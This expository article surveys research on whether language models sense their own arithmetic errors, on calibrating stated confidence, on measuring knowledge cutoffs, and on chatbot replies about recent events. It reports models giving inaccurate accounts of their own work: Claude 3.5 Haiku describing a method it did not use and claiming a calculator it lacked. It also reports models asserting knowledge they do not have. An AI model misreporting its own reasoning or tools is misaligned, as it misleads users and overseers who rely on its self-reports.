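These results make it plausible that a frontier model adding 80-digit numbers has some internal signal of its errors, but they don't establish it, because a wrong answer to a competition problem often comes from a wrong approach, which may leave a different trace from a lost carry. Outside researchers can't read the activations of most commercial models. Strong models also make few mistakes to learn from, which is why *DirEAG* (2026), a study of stated confidence on arithmetic word problems, used mid-sized open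 models. GPT-6.1 Sol made only three errors in the *Sketchpad* tests, far too few to train a probe.

### Why models make little use of the signal

Telling a model that a step looks wrong does not guarantee that it will correct the step. When their detector flagged a step in a word problem, Sun and colleagues added a message such as "That step looks suspicious. Let's re-do just this step:" and let Gemma recompute it. With the best messages, Gemma fixed 21 of 178 real errors (11.8%). With a longer message, written as if the model were admitting the error and promising to work step by step, it fixed only 11. With most of the messages, Gemma did not change any of the 22 correct steps that the detector had flagged by mistake.

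Wen and colleagues tried the same approach on Qwen3-4B, where it fixed 0.08% of the wrong digits. They did better by making the correction outside the model. One probe reads the last digit of the current column's total, another estimates the carry potential from the columns to the right, and a program checks whether the digit the model wrote fits both.

In 123 + 343 + 136 = 602, the hundreds digits add up to 5 and the carry potential is 1.02. If the model loses the carry, it writes 5 instead of 6. If the second probe then estimates the potential at 1.30, only a carry of 1 is plausible, so the program changes the 5 to a 6. If the probe estimates it at 1.04, a tolerance of 0.1 allows a carry of either 0 or 1, so the program accepts the incorrect 5.

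With that tolerance, the method fixed 30.5% of wrong digits and preserved 98.1% of right ones, raising the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. Without it, the method fixed 44.4% of wrong digits but made more right ones wrong, so the share rose to only 87.3%. The method was weakest at estimating the carry. In a separate comparison without the tolerance, replacing the probe's estimate of the carry with the true value brought accuracy to 96.0%, while using the true column total brought it to only 90.5%.

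So the activations contain usable information that the written digits do not reflect, but it is a poor basis for correcting long answers. If the program makes 1.9% of correct digits wrong, independently for each digit, a correct 50-digit answer has about a 61% chance of ending up with at least one error.

The order in which a network does things may be part of the difficulty. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) showed four small open models short solutions containing lines such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples" and asked whether they were valid. Three of the models were right 86 to 99% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-1.5B about 60%. All four could compute 5 + 8 correctly, but they had great difficulty when the final answer repeated the wrong sum, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". Qwen's accuracy fell to 12%.

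Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the judgement largely to attention heads, components that move information between tokens. These heads compare the digits of the two stated results, so they detect a mismatch but miss an error repeated in both. They sit in the lower and middle layers, and the network finishes computing 5 + 8 only in higher layers, too late for the comparison. When the researchers added activations from layer 22 to those in layer 1, Qwen's accuracy on repeated errors rose by around 81 percentage points. Written reasoning is a more practical workaround, because a result the model writes down enters the early layers on the next forward pass.

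Training can build in this kind of check. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote out its attempts and judged them, and switching off as few as three attention heads could disable the judging. Checking a sum is harder, because in Countdown the question includes the target and the model only has to compare its result with it.

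Models also correct an error less often when it is in their own output than when the same error comes from an outside source. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured this shortfall, which averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the shortfall by 89.3%. This suggests that the shortfall comes more from habit than from inability. Models trained on text with few examples of self-correction rarely produce the words that begin a correction.

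Reasoning models have had plenty of practice at rechecking their work, and they can also do too much of it. Zhang and colleagues found that they often kept working after reaching the right answer. Stopping them once a probe was confident enough that the answer was right cut the number of tokens by up to 24% without reducing accuracy.

### Reading confidence off the digits

Probes need access to a model's activations. Token probabilities are easier to obtain, at least for open models, but in arithmetic they can be misleading about which parts of an answer are hard.

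The clearest demonstration is an old study, *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024), which tested Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2 on multiplication without written reasoning. To measure confidence, the researchers ran each model many times with random parts of the network switched off and looked at how much support each digit received. This differs from ordinary token probability, though it also concerns the next piece of text. On products of two five-digit numbers, the average confidence in the correct digit was as follows:

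| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, with all earlier digits supplied correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

This is the reverse of what arithmetic would suggest, because the last digit of 592 × 392 requires only 2 × 2 = 4, whereas the first digit can depend on the whole calculation. For example, 316 × 316 is 99,856 but 317 × 317 is 100,489. Most products are not so close to a change in first digit, and the researchers think the models take a shortcut, such as rounding 592 × 392 to 600 × 400 = 240,000, which has the same first digit as the correct answer, 232,064. The two Llama models wrote the final 4 in only about 20% of samples. At that point, their most likely choice was to end the number a digit early.

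Supplying the earlier digits raised confidence in the last one in every case, although it should make no difference. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a model's activations differ after right and wrong digits, and that a model that has started to make mistakes tends to keep making them. Sinha and colleagues later found much the same pattern across the turns of a conversation. Some of the effect may simply arise because a model that has written wrong digits also loses track of how many remain.

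The least accurate digits can also be at the left-hand end of the number. Gemma got the first digit wrong in almost all of its incorrect answers, and several of the models that Bie and colleagues tested were more accurate near the right-hand end. Readers therefore can't rely on a general rule about which digits to trust.

Averaging can also hide a single weak token. In an answer of seven tokens, six might have a probability of 0.99 and the one that depends on a difficult carry only 0.55. The average is a safe-looking 0.93, but the probability of the whole answer is 0.52. If Wen and colleagues are right that errors lie between neighbouring digits in the final layer, a close carry should often split the probability in this way, and the lowest probability in the answer would be a better sign of an error than the average. Neither measure may reveal a misaligned sum, because once a model has shifted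 one of the numbers, each later digit can follow correctly from the shifted version and the probabilities could stay high.

### A model's account of its own working

A model asked how it got its answer may describe a calculation it didn't do. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had added 36 and 59 by the method taught in school, but it had used a different one. The Anthropic researchers who traced the calculation attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe the school method. It learned its actual method as training adjusted the network to predict the right digits, and nothing required its explanation to match that method.

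The same model once claimed to have used a calculator to find the cosine of 23,423, but it had none. The researchers saw no sign of a calculation in the network and concluded that the model was probably guessing, though they noted that their method could have missed one.

An accurate report isn't necessarily evidence of self-knowledge either. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models' reports about their internal states are often inaccurate. It counts a report as introspection only if the model draws on something it registered internally before putting it into words, and not merely on reading its own output. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that, in the tests of self-report it examined, a simple probe that saw only the model's input did as well as the model.

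A model that gives 95% confidence for five-digit sums and 40% for 80-digit ones could be well calibrated even if it based its confidence only on the number of digits. To show that it can tell when a particular calculation has gone wrong, it would have to give lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones among sums of the same length and difficulty.

### Training stated confidence on arithmetic

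Lin, Hilton and Evans made an early attempt in 2022 to train a model to state its confidence in arithmetic answers. Researchers have since moved mostly to word problems and competition mathematics, where they often use the model's own success rate as the training target for its stated confidence.

*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) applies that method to two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers sampled ten solutions to each grade-school problem and used the share that reached the right answer as the target confidence, so seven right solutions out of ten would give a target of 70%. After training, the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy better, including on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The models also began to check their work when their confidence was low, although nobody had trained them to.

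Confidence training also seems to change the model internally. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that in Llama-3-8B, the training strengthened the link between the model's late-layer activations and the confidence it expressed, so errors that had been given high confidence were now given low confidence. It did not simply lower every confidence figure. Such training can apparently give a model a way to report information it already has.

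Models' reports of their own confidence are still rough, however. RLCR is a reinforcement-learning method that trains a model's confidence along with its answers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model trained with RLCR had an average confidence 23 points above its accuracy on MinervaMath, a hard set of problems, but was underconfident on the easier MATH-500. Adding a round of training before RLCR cut the calibration error from 23% to 12% on the hard set and from 7.5% to 3.9% on the easy one.

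Stated confidence is rough partly because the model has to print a single figure. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), which works with Qwen3-8B on mathematics and code, also reads the probabilities of the digits the model could have printed. If 0.6 and 0.8 were equally likely, the model would print one or the other, but the weighted average would be 0.7. *DirEAG* also treats stated confidence as evidence that must be converted into a probability. In its tests on three sets of arithmetic word problems, combining and rescaling the stated figures gave better calibration than using them unchanged.

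### Checks that catch different mistakes

A sum has the advantage that a model, or its reader, can test the answer without any insight into how the model produced it. One test is the remainder check that exposed the error in the 20-digit sum, known as casting out nines. For 555555 + 123456 = 679011, it goes like this:

- The digits of 555555 add up to 30, which leaves a remainder of 3 on division by 9.
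- The digits of 123456 add up to 21, which also leaves 3.
- The answer should therefore leave 3 + 3 = 6. The digits of 679011 add up to 24, which does.

This sum contains a close carry, because the hundreds column adds up to 5 + 4 + 1 = 10. A model that fails to carry from it writes 678011. Those digits add up to 23, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 9, so the check fails. The check also catches any other answer in which exactly one digit is off by one, because the error is then a power of ten, and every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1. It would miss two such errors in opposite directions, because they cancel out.

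The check also misses the misaligned answer 5679006, whose digits add up to 33 and leave the expected remainder of 6. The misalignment in effect puts a zero on the end of 555555, which multiplies it by ten without changing the sum of its digits or the remainder. The check would miss a shift of three places, the most common slip in some models, for the same reason.

An estimate of size catches the misaligned answer but is useless against the lost carry, which changes the total by only 0.15%.

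Casting out nines catches single carry slips and the size estimate catches misaligned answers, so the value of passing either check depends on which errors a model makes. If 80 of 100 answers are right, 10 contain a single carry slip and 10 are misaligned but otherwise correct, casting out nines rejects the 10 slips and passes the other 90. An answer that passes then has an 89% chance of being right. Adding the size estimate removes the misaligned answers too. In practice, models tend to make further mistakes after the first six digits of a misaligned answer, so Bie and colleagues classify an answer as misaligned if those six digits match the shifted sum. Many of the further mistakes would change the remainder, so casting out nines would catch them.

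A related test, using remainders after division by 11, usually catches shifts of one or three places. It would fail here because 555555 happens to be a multiple of 11.

### When a second attempt is evidence

The most natural check is to ask the model to do the sum again, but this helps only if the second attempt could go wrong in a different way. If a 50-digit sum has ten close carries and the model has a 5% chance of error at each, it has a 60% chance of getting the sum right. If the errors on a second attempt are independent of those on the first, the two answers will agree about 37% of the time, and an answer they agree on has a 97% chance of being right. If the errors come from the sum itself, so that the model makes the same ones every time, the answers will always agree and the chance stays at 60%.

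Bie and colleagues found that close-carry errors in different columns of one sum look largely independent. They did not test repeated attempts at the same sum, so their finding doesn't settle which case applies.

A model that answers directly will probably repeat itself often when asked the same question again. Given the same input, the network computes essentially the same probabilities each time, and only the random choice of token varies. If the wrong token 700 has a probability of 0.55 and the right token 800 has 0.42, repeated sampling mainly gives estimates of those two probabilities. A majority vote will then tend to pick the wrong answer, and is more likely to do so with 101 samples than with 15. The split between answers still shows uncertainty that a single answer would not.

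When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, disagreement between its samples can't reveal the error. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined trivia and science questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its default reply and in 15 further samples. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many of these repeated errors, or slightly more. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a measure based on disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.88 for the varying errors and 0.46 for the repeated ones, slightly worse than chance.

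Asking a different model is a better check than asking the same model again. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. Tan and colleagues did not test arithmetic, where a second model may expose some errors but not others. Models that split numbers into tokens differently tend to misalign them by different amounts, so they are unlikely to produce the same misaligned total. But a close carry is in the same column for every model, and a mistake there shifts the next digit in the same direction. Two models could therefore make the same carry error more often than two people guessing at a trivia question would give the same wrong answer.

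Changing the method helps for the same reason. Adding column by column from the right, in writing and preferably in a new chat, removes the need to predict carries. Subtraction can also check the total. Subtracting 123456 from a correct total should leave 555555, but subtracting it from 5679006 leaves 5555550, which has one digit too many.

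## Where a model's knowledge of the world ends, and whether it can tell

A model needs rough estimates of when its training data ends and of today's date to recognise that a question is about an event after its training, but training doesn't reliably provide either.

### Four different cutoffs

The stated cutoff is the date in the developer's documentation. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model gives when a user asks, and it may be different. The measured cutoff is the date after which the model's answers to questions about dated events are no better than chance. Researchers can also ask the model whether it can answer each question, and find the date after which it mostly stops answering yes.

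Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, worked out these dates for four large models, using questions about the US economy and stock prices:

| Model | Stated | Self-reported | Measured | Claims to know until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sept 2024 | Oct 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | none given | July 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
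| Llama-3.3-70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |

GPT-5's dates are nearly the same. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, gives the same cutoff as its developer, but its answers to these questions are accurate only up to mid-2021. It still responds that it knows the answers for the next seven quarters.

### Why training data has no clean end

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of measuring a model's cutoff instead of relying on the date its developer gives. They measured this "effective cutoff" separately for each source in the training data. For Wikipedia, they collected about 5,000 of the most frequently edited articles, with one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives to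 each token of a text, so an average of 0.25 means a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model, so the effective cutoff is the month with the lowest perplexity.

GPT-J and Pythia best predicted the version of Wikipedia from March 2020, the date of the copy in their training data. The data's compilers had included that copy three times. The RedPajama models' training data included a copy from March 2023, but those models best predicted versions from mid-2019.

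Cheng and colleagues searched the RedPajama training data for the reason and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A crawl made in 2023 still picks up Wikipedia text dating back to 2016, including copies on other websites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters missed some copies that differed only in spacing, and they can treat several versions of one article as different documents. These copies affect a model's effective cutoff. A variant of Pythia trained with duplicates removed, including the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, had an earlier and less sharp effective cutoff.

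A model with an effective cutoff of mid-2019 has seen more text describing the world as it was in 2019 than as it was in 2022, though it may still know some things about 2022. If a company changed its chief executive in 2021 and four out of five pages in the data still name the old one, the model may well give the old name, even though its data covers the change.

A model's training data contains less text about the months just before its cutoff, because people go on writing about an event for years. A football match played in the last month before the cutoff may appear only in match reports, while one from five years earlier also appears in season histories and players' biographies. A model can therefore have very little text to learn from about those months, even if the developer states the cutoff accurately.

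After the main training run, developers fine-tune a model on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that a stated cutoff may cover only the main run, so fine-tuning can add a little newer information. In the paper's example, the researchers asked a GPT-4o model from August 2024, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct city and date, November 15. The researchers acknowledge that this may have been a good guess, because by October the press was already discussing a visit.

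A system prompt, the hidden instructions a product gives its model, can also add facts. In Anthropic's Claude app, the system prompt for a model with a November 2024 cutoff reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025. The only firm limit on what the model itself has learned is its release date, unless the developer updates the model later.

Self-reported cutoffs can also be wrong because text written before a model was trained can't describe that model, though it may describe earlier ones at length. In *LLMLagBench*, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021. OpenAI's own date was July 2024, and the measured cutoff was September 2023. September 2021 was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, so GPT-OSS-120B was probably repeating a date from web pages about its predecessor. Grok 4 gave a date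 in late 2023, about a year too early.

A developer can teach a model the right cutoff date during fine-tuning or put it in the system prompt. Repeating that date doesn't show that the model can examine its own knowledge. Llama-3.3-70B repeats Meta's cutoff date exactly but is still wrong about how far its knowledge of the economy extends.

### Finding the break in a model's answers

Measuring perplexity requires access to token probabilities, but *LLMLagBench* needs only a model's answers. Its 1,713 questions come from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, about seven for each week, and were checked by hand to make sure nobody could have predicted the answers. One question is who was shot outside a New York hotel early on December 4, 2024. The prompt instructs the model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for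 agreement with the correct one.

An algorithm called PELT looks for breaks in the scores, arranged by date. It divides the sequence into stretches whose scores stay close to their own average, and it penalizes each extra division so that noise doesn't register as a break. Grok 4's scores averaged 1.67 until November 2024. The algorithm found one break that month and another at the start of January 2025. Over the same period, the share of questions that Grok 4 declined to answer rose from 6.5% to 77%.

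Many models also have an earlier, partial break. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. At least eleven models from nine developers have a break in the same eight days of February 2023. *LLMLagBench* suggests that such breaks correspond to separate phases of training, but nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a phase in the same week. A change in the supply of web text, or in the difficulty of the questions, would better explain the shared timing.

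The refusal rates after a model's last break are harder to interpret, ranging from 13% for Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Size can't be the main reason they differ, since Ministral 8B refused 92% and Llama 3.1 8B refused 81%, both more than the larger Gemma 3-27B, which refused 46%. *LLMLagBench* does suggest, though, that small models are more prone to invent answers about recent events. Refusals can also hide knowledge, because a model trained to decline questions about anything after a certain date will score close to zero from that date on, whatever its training data contained.

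*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured cutoffs for newer models on a single financial task. Jia gave each model only a month and asked up to 20 times what the market outcome had been. The measured cutoff is the last month for which the model still recalled an outcome more than 10% of the time. Twelve models gave usable results, with cutoffs from December 2023 to October 2025. Of the seven that also had an official cutoff, five had an earlier measured cutoff, one matched and one was a month later. GPT-5.5's measured cutoff was June 2025, six months before its official one.

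Anthropic now publishes two dates for its models, the date the training data ends and an earlier date up to which it considers the model's knowledge reliable. Claude Sonnet 5's measured cutoff was three months before the earlier of its two dates.

Jia's method counts how often a model offers an outcome, right or wrong, though a separate check excludes models whose recalled outcomes are no better than chance. The result therefore partly measures how readily a model gives an answer, which may help explain some disagreements between measured cutoffs. Llama 3.1 70B had a cutoff of December 2023 by this method, the same as Meta's date. On the news questions in *LLMLagBench*, both that model and the closely related Llama-3.3-70B had their last break in September 2023. On the economic figures that Qian and colleagues used, Llama-3.3-70B was accurate only until mid-2021. A measured cutoff is therefore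 specific to a kind of question, and a model may correctly name the winner of an election but not the mortgage rate that month.

### The jump in forecasting errors

A fall in accuracy might also occur because the later questions are harder. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events whose outcomes were already known. Nine models gave a probability for each. The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

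B = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability given to "yes", and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The models averaged 0.11 (lower is better) on questions settled before any of their stated cutoffs. They averaged 0.24 on questions settled after all of the cutoffs, hardly better than always answering 50%. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the first set and 0.243 on the second, counting only forecasts made in the first two weeks of each question. So the later questions were barely harder for people, who had to forecast both sets. The models' training data, however, could have included the outcomes of the earlier set.

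The error also rose at a different time for each model, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 at its stated cutoff of September 2024 and by about 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 at the start of 2025, around its own cutoff. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's, GPT-5.1's error was 0.204 and DeepSeek-V3.2's was 0.136. On questions that were new to both models, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so it was not a better forecaster in general.

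Models showed these jumps even when Li and colleagues told them to use only what was known before January 2023 and to reason in writing. When models answered directly, the date instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets of questions. The written reasoning rarely mentioned anything after that date, yet the forecasts were better than they should have been. Models evidently can't ignore what they know when told to, and readers can't tell from the written reasoning whether they have.

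You can't tell from a Brier score of 0.24 whether a model recognised its own ignorance. A suitably uncertain model that always answered 50% would score almost the same as a badly overconfident one that gave 90% to the outcome it rated more likely and was right 71% of the time.

### Why a model doesn't know today's date

A model has no clock. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, are the same on the day of its release and two years later, and the calculations it does with them don't depend on the date. Unless the user or the product's software supplies the date, the model can only infer it from the text it is given and what it has learned.

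A model that treats the end of its training data as the present can make errors even on questions that don't involve news. If its data ends in September 2024 and a user asks in January 2026 how old someone born in June 2000 is, it will answer 24 instead of 25.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found that models contain two separate indications of the current year. One is in their grammar. The researchers gave models the words "In 1960 there", "In 2030 there" and so on, and looked at whether the likeliest next word was a past form such as "was" or a present or future one such as "is" or "will". The first year for which the past became less likely is the model's implied current year. In 13 models that had been through only the main training run, it was 0.85 years from the end of the training data on average. Cheng and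 colleagues' perplexity method, which tracks the most familiar version of Wikipedia, was off by 2.71 years for the same models.

The other indication is the year a model gives when asked. After its main training, the small open model OLMo2-1B's answers varied by many years from prompt to prompt. After fine-tuning, it always answered 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning examples. When the researchers added 200 to every year in those examples, the model answered 2223.

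Telling a model the date changes the year it states but has much less effect on its verb tenses. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a version of OLMo2-1B with a system prompt that stated the current year, then tried 351 years in that prompt. The model repeated the year correctly 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched in only 1.7% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the larger models tested, always repeated the year correctly, and its tenses matched 53.3% of the time.

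The researchers did not test whether these habits of tense affect answers about the news. A model that treats 2024 as the present could plausibly mistake a report from 2026 for a prediction or a hoax, even with the correct date in its system prompt. The date lets the model infer that something may have happened since its training data ended, but adds no knowledge of what happened.

### Asking a model whether it knows

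Even with the right date and cutoff, a model would still have to judge which facts it knows. Qian and colleagues built a benchmark called FinDendro to compare what models know with what they claim to know. It has 2,226 facts dated from 1999 to 2026: 1,353 monthly economic figures such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 month-end share prices of large US companies, and 333 outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Models answer multiple-choice questions from memory, without tools.

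The first version of each question asks only for the value. For example, the options for US inflation in June 2023 are 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. A second version lists each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value". The model's choice among these eight options shows both its answer and whether it claims to know it.

Some of the questions are easy to answer without remembering anything. Many economic figures hardly move from month to month, so repeating the previous month's value would pick the right option for 47% of the numerical facts. Qian and colleagues leave these out when they measure knowledge. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so they measure a model's accuracy separately for rises, cuts and months with no change, then average the three. Always answering "unchanged" therefore scores only a third.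 After these controls, 1,340 facts remain, and guessing would get about 27% right.

| Model | Right | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

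Models can understate what they know as well as overstate it. GPT-5, which could reason before choosing, claimed to know far fewer facts than it got right. The two small Qwen models, which answered directly, claimed to know about 70% of the facts but did little better than guessing.

The difference between GPT-5's 76% and 38% is somewhat exaggerated, though, because the first figure covers the 1,340 controlled facts and the second covers all 2,226. The paper's other results imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts. Some of its right answers must also have been lucky guesses. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, it would need to know only about 67% of the facts to get 76% right.

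Much of the remaining gap may depend on what counts as knowing. GPT-5 picked the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know it only 5% of the time. For Intel's closing price in January 2021, it said it didn't know but chose the correct option, $55.51. The options are about one typical monthly change apart, or roughly $4.40 for a $55 share that moves by 8% a month. A model that remembered only that Intel was at about $54 would choose the right option, and could truthfully say it didn't know the closing price.

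For someone testing a model's forecasts, even this vague memory is a problem, because it lets the model pass off recall as prediction.

A model's claim to know a fact is some evidence that it will answer correctly. Within the same period, GPT-4o was right 39 percentage points more often on facts it claimed to know than on the others. The difference was 28 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 18 for GPT-5 and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

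Qian and colleagues date the end of a model's knowledge to the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above a threshold halfway between chance and its accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. If a model gets 75% of those facts right, the threshold is 51%. They date the end of its claims to the last quarter in which it claims to know at least half as often as it did for 2015 to 2020. With a lower threshold, Llama-3.3-70B's long gap between the two dates hardly changes, but GPT-4o's grows from one quarter to six, so its one-quarter gap in the first table is much less certain.

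### When "I don't know" is one of the options

Past their measured cutoffs, the four larger models were much more cautious than the chatbots that denied the raid on Caracas. When asked about these later facts, GPT-5 said it didn't know almost every time, so it almost never made a confident error. GPT-4o said it didn't know 97% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 96% and Llama-3.3-70B 78%. For facts from the period they knew about, the rates were 46% for GPT-5, 60% for GPT-4o, 57% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 22% for Llama-3.3-70B.

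The form of the question probably helps. Every list of choices in this version includes "I do not know", and the model can choose it without penalty because it also gives a best guess. Each question also names a month, so a model that has learned its stated cutoff can compare the two dates. A user who asks who coaches Paris Saint-Germain doesn't offer "I do not know" as an option or give a date.

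Models can over-claim even when they have the option to say "I don't know", as the small Qwen models did. *LLMLagBench* also offers this option, yet GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of questions about events after its measured cutoff. Neither study asked the same questions with and without the option, so the size of its effect is unknown. Qian and colleagues warn that models may make different claims when they answer in their own words.

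Small changes of wording affect how often models claim to know something. When the question asked for a prediction instead of a recollection, GPT-4o's claims of knowledge rose from 20% to 33% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 48% to 63%. Qian and colleagues then told the models to answer as if it were the last day of the month before the one in question. GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims rose from 37% to 46%. A model's claim to know something evidently depends partly on the role the question gives it.

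### Signs that an answer may be out of date

A model can have good reason to doubt an answer without knowing what has replaced it. If a football club has changed its coach every two years on average, the coach named in three-year-old data has probably gone. Assuming that changes happen at a constant average rate ρ per year, the chance of at least one change in t years is

1 − e^(−ρt)

For the club, ρ is 0.5 and t is 3, which gives a 78% chance that the coach has left. For an office that changes hands every eight years, the chance of a change over the same three years is 31%. The estimate for the club would be the same whether or not the coach had left, so it requires no information from after the cutoff.

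Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, looked for a signal of outdated facts in six open models with up to 9 billion parameters, using 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, company owners and the chairs of organisations. They trained probes on the models' activations to predict whether the holder had changed since each model's cutoff. The probes had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93 on facts they had not seen, for years after the cutoff. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, and other measures of confidence were little better.

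The rate formula, without access to the model, reached 0.71 on facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff. The probes reached 0.91 on the same questions, so they used information beyond the average rate of change. The study doesn't identify that information, but it might include details of a politician's term or a coach's contract. The probes did worse on facts that rarely appear with dates in a large open collection of training text.

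Elbadry and colleagues also compared pairs of models on facts that had changed between one model's cutoff and the other's. On identical questions, the probe for the older model gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. They take this as evidence that the signal reflects each model's own knowledge. But they trained each probe on labels based on that model's cutoff, so the probes themselves may account for part of the difference.

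The models' answers reflected little of the signal. In 31% of the answers that named someone who had left the post before the model's cutoff, the model was more certain of its first word than in the typical correct answer. The probe was a better guide to which answers needed checking. Checking 20% of the answers, chosen by the probe's score, would catch 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for the rate formula and 45% for the model's uncertainty about its first word.

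## How models answer about events after their training

A model still produces text when someone asks about an event it has never read about. Its replies fall into four types, and one reply can mix several.

Some replies contain invented details. A model working from memory alone might make up the score of last night's match, for example. In August 2026 the British fact-checker Full Fact reported that Grok had wrongly cited a Manchester City Council lease notice as evidence that preparations for what became Number 10 North had begun before Andy Burnham was elected as an MP. At least one chatbot in Full Fact's test gave links to web pages, so memory was not its only source.

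Other replies give an outdated answer as current. On January 3, 2026, a few hours after US forces had flown Nicolás Maduro out of Venezuela, ChatGPT wrote "Maduro is still in power in Venezuela", according to WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. The reply also fits the third type, denial, because it began by stating that no capture had taken place.

In the fourth type of answer, the model says the event may be too recent for it to know about. Claude came close to this the same morning, when it replied that it had no information about such a raid and that nothing like it had happened as of its January 2025 cutoff.

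A user who asks why something happened has already heard the news, so if the model denies that it happened, the user may notice the conflict and check. An invented score is harder to catch because it doesn't conflict with anything the user knows. An outdated answer can be harder still, since it will match plenty of older web pages.

The form of the question probably influences which type of answer the model gives. "Who won?" requires the model to supply a name. "Who is the president?" has an older answer in the training data. "Why did it happen?" assumes that the event happened, which the model can accept or reject.

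### Four chatbots on one morning

US helicopters flew over Caracas at about 2 am local time on January 3. A few hours later, President Trump announced the capture of Nicolás Maduro on social media. Shortly before 9 am Eastern time, WIRED asked four chatbots, "Why did the United States invade Venezuela and capture its leader Nicolás Maduro?"

| Chatbot | Stated cutoff | Did it search? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
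| Gemini (Gemini 3) | January 2025 | Yes, citing 15 sources | Confirmed the attack and gave both governments' accounts of the reasons |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | January 2025 | Yes, after a first reply from memory, listing 10 sources | Had no information at first, then summarised the morning's events |
| ChatGPT (5.1) | September 2024 | Apparently not | "That didn't happen" |
| Perplexity | Model not disclosed | Unclear | Rejected the premise of the question |

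Gemini and Claude got it right because they searched. Their stated cutoffs were also about a year before the raid, so newer training data can't explain their correct answers. ChatGPT's reply and the first few lines of Claude's both came from models with no record of a raid. Claude wrote, "This hasn't happened as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2025", which was true. ChatGPT left out the date, which made its statement false.

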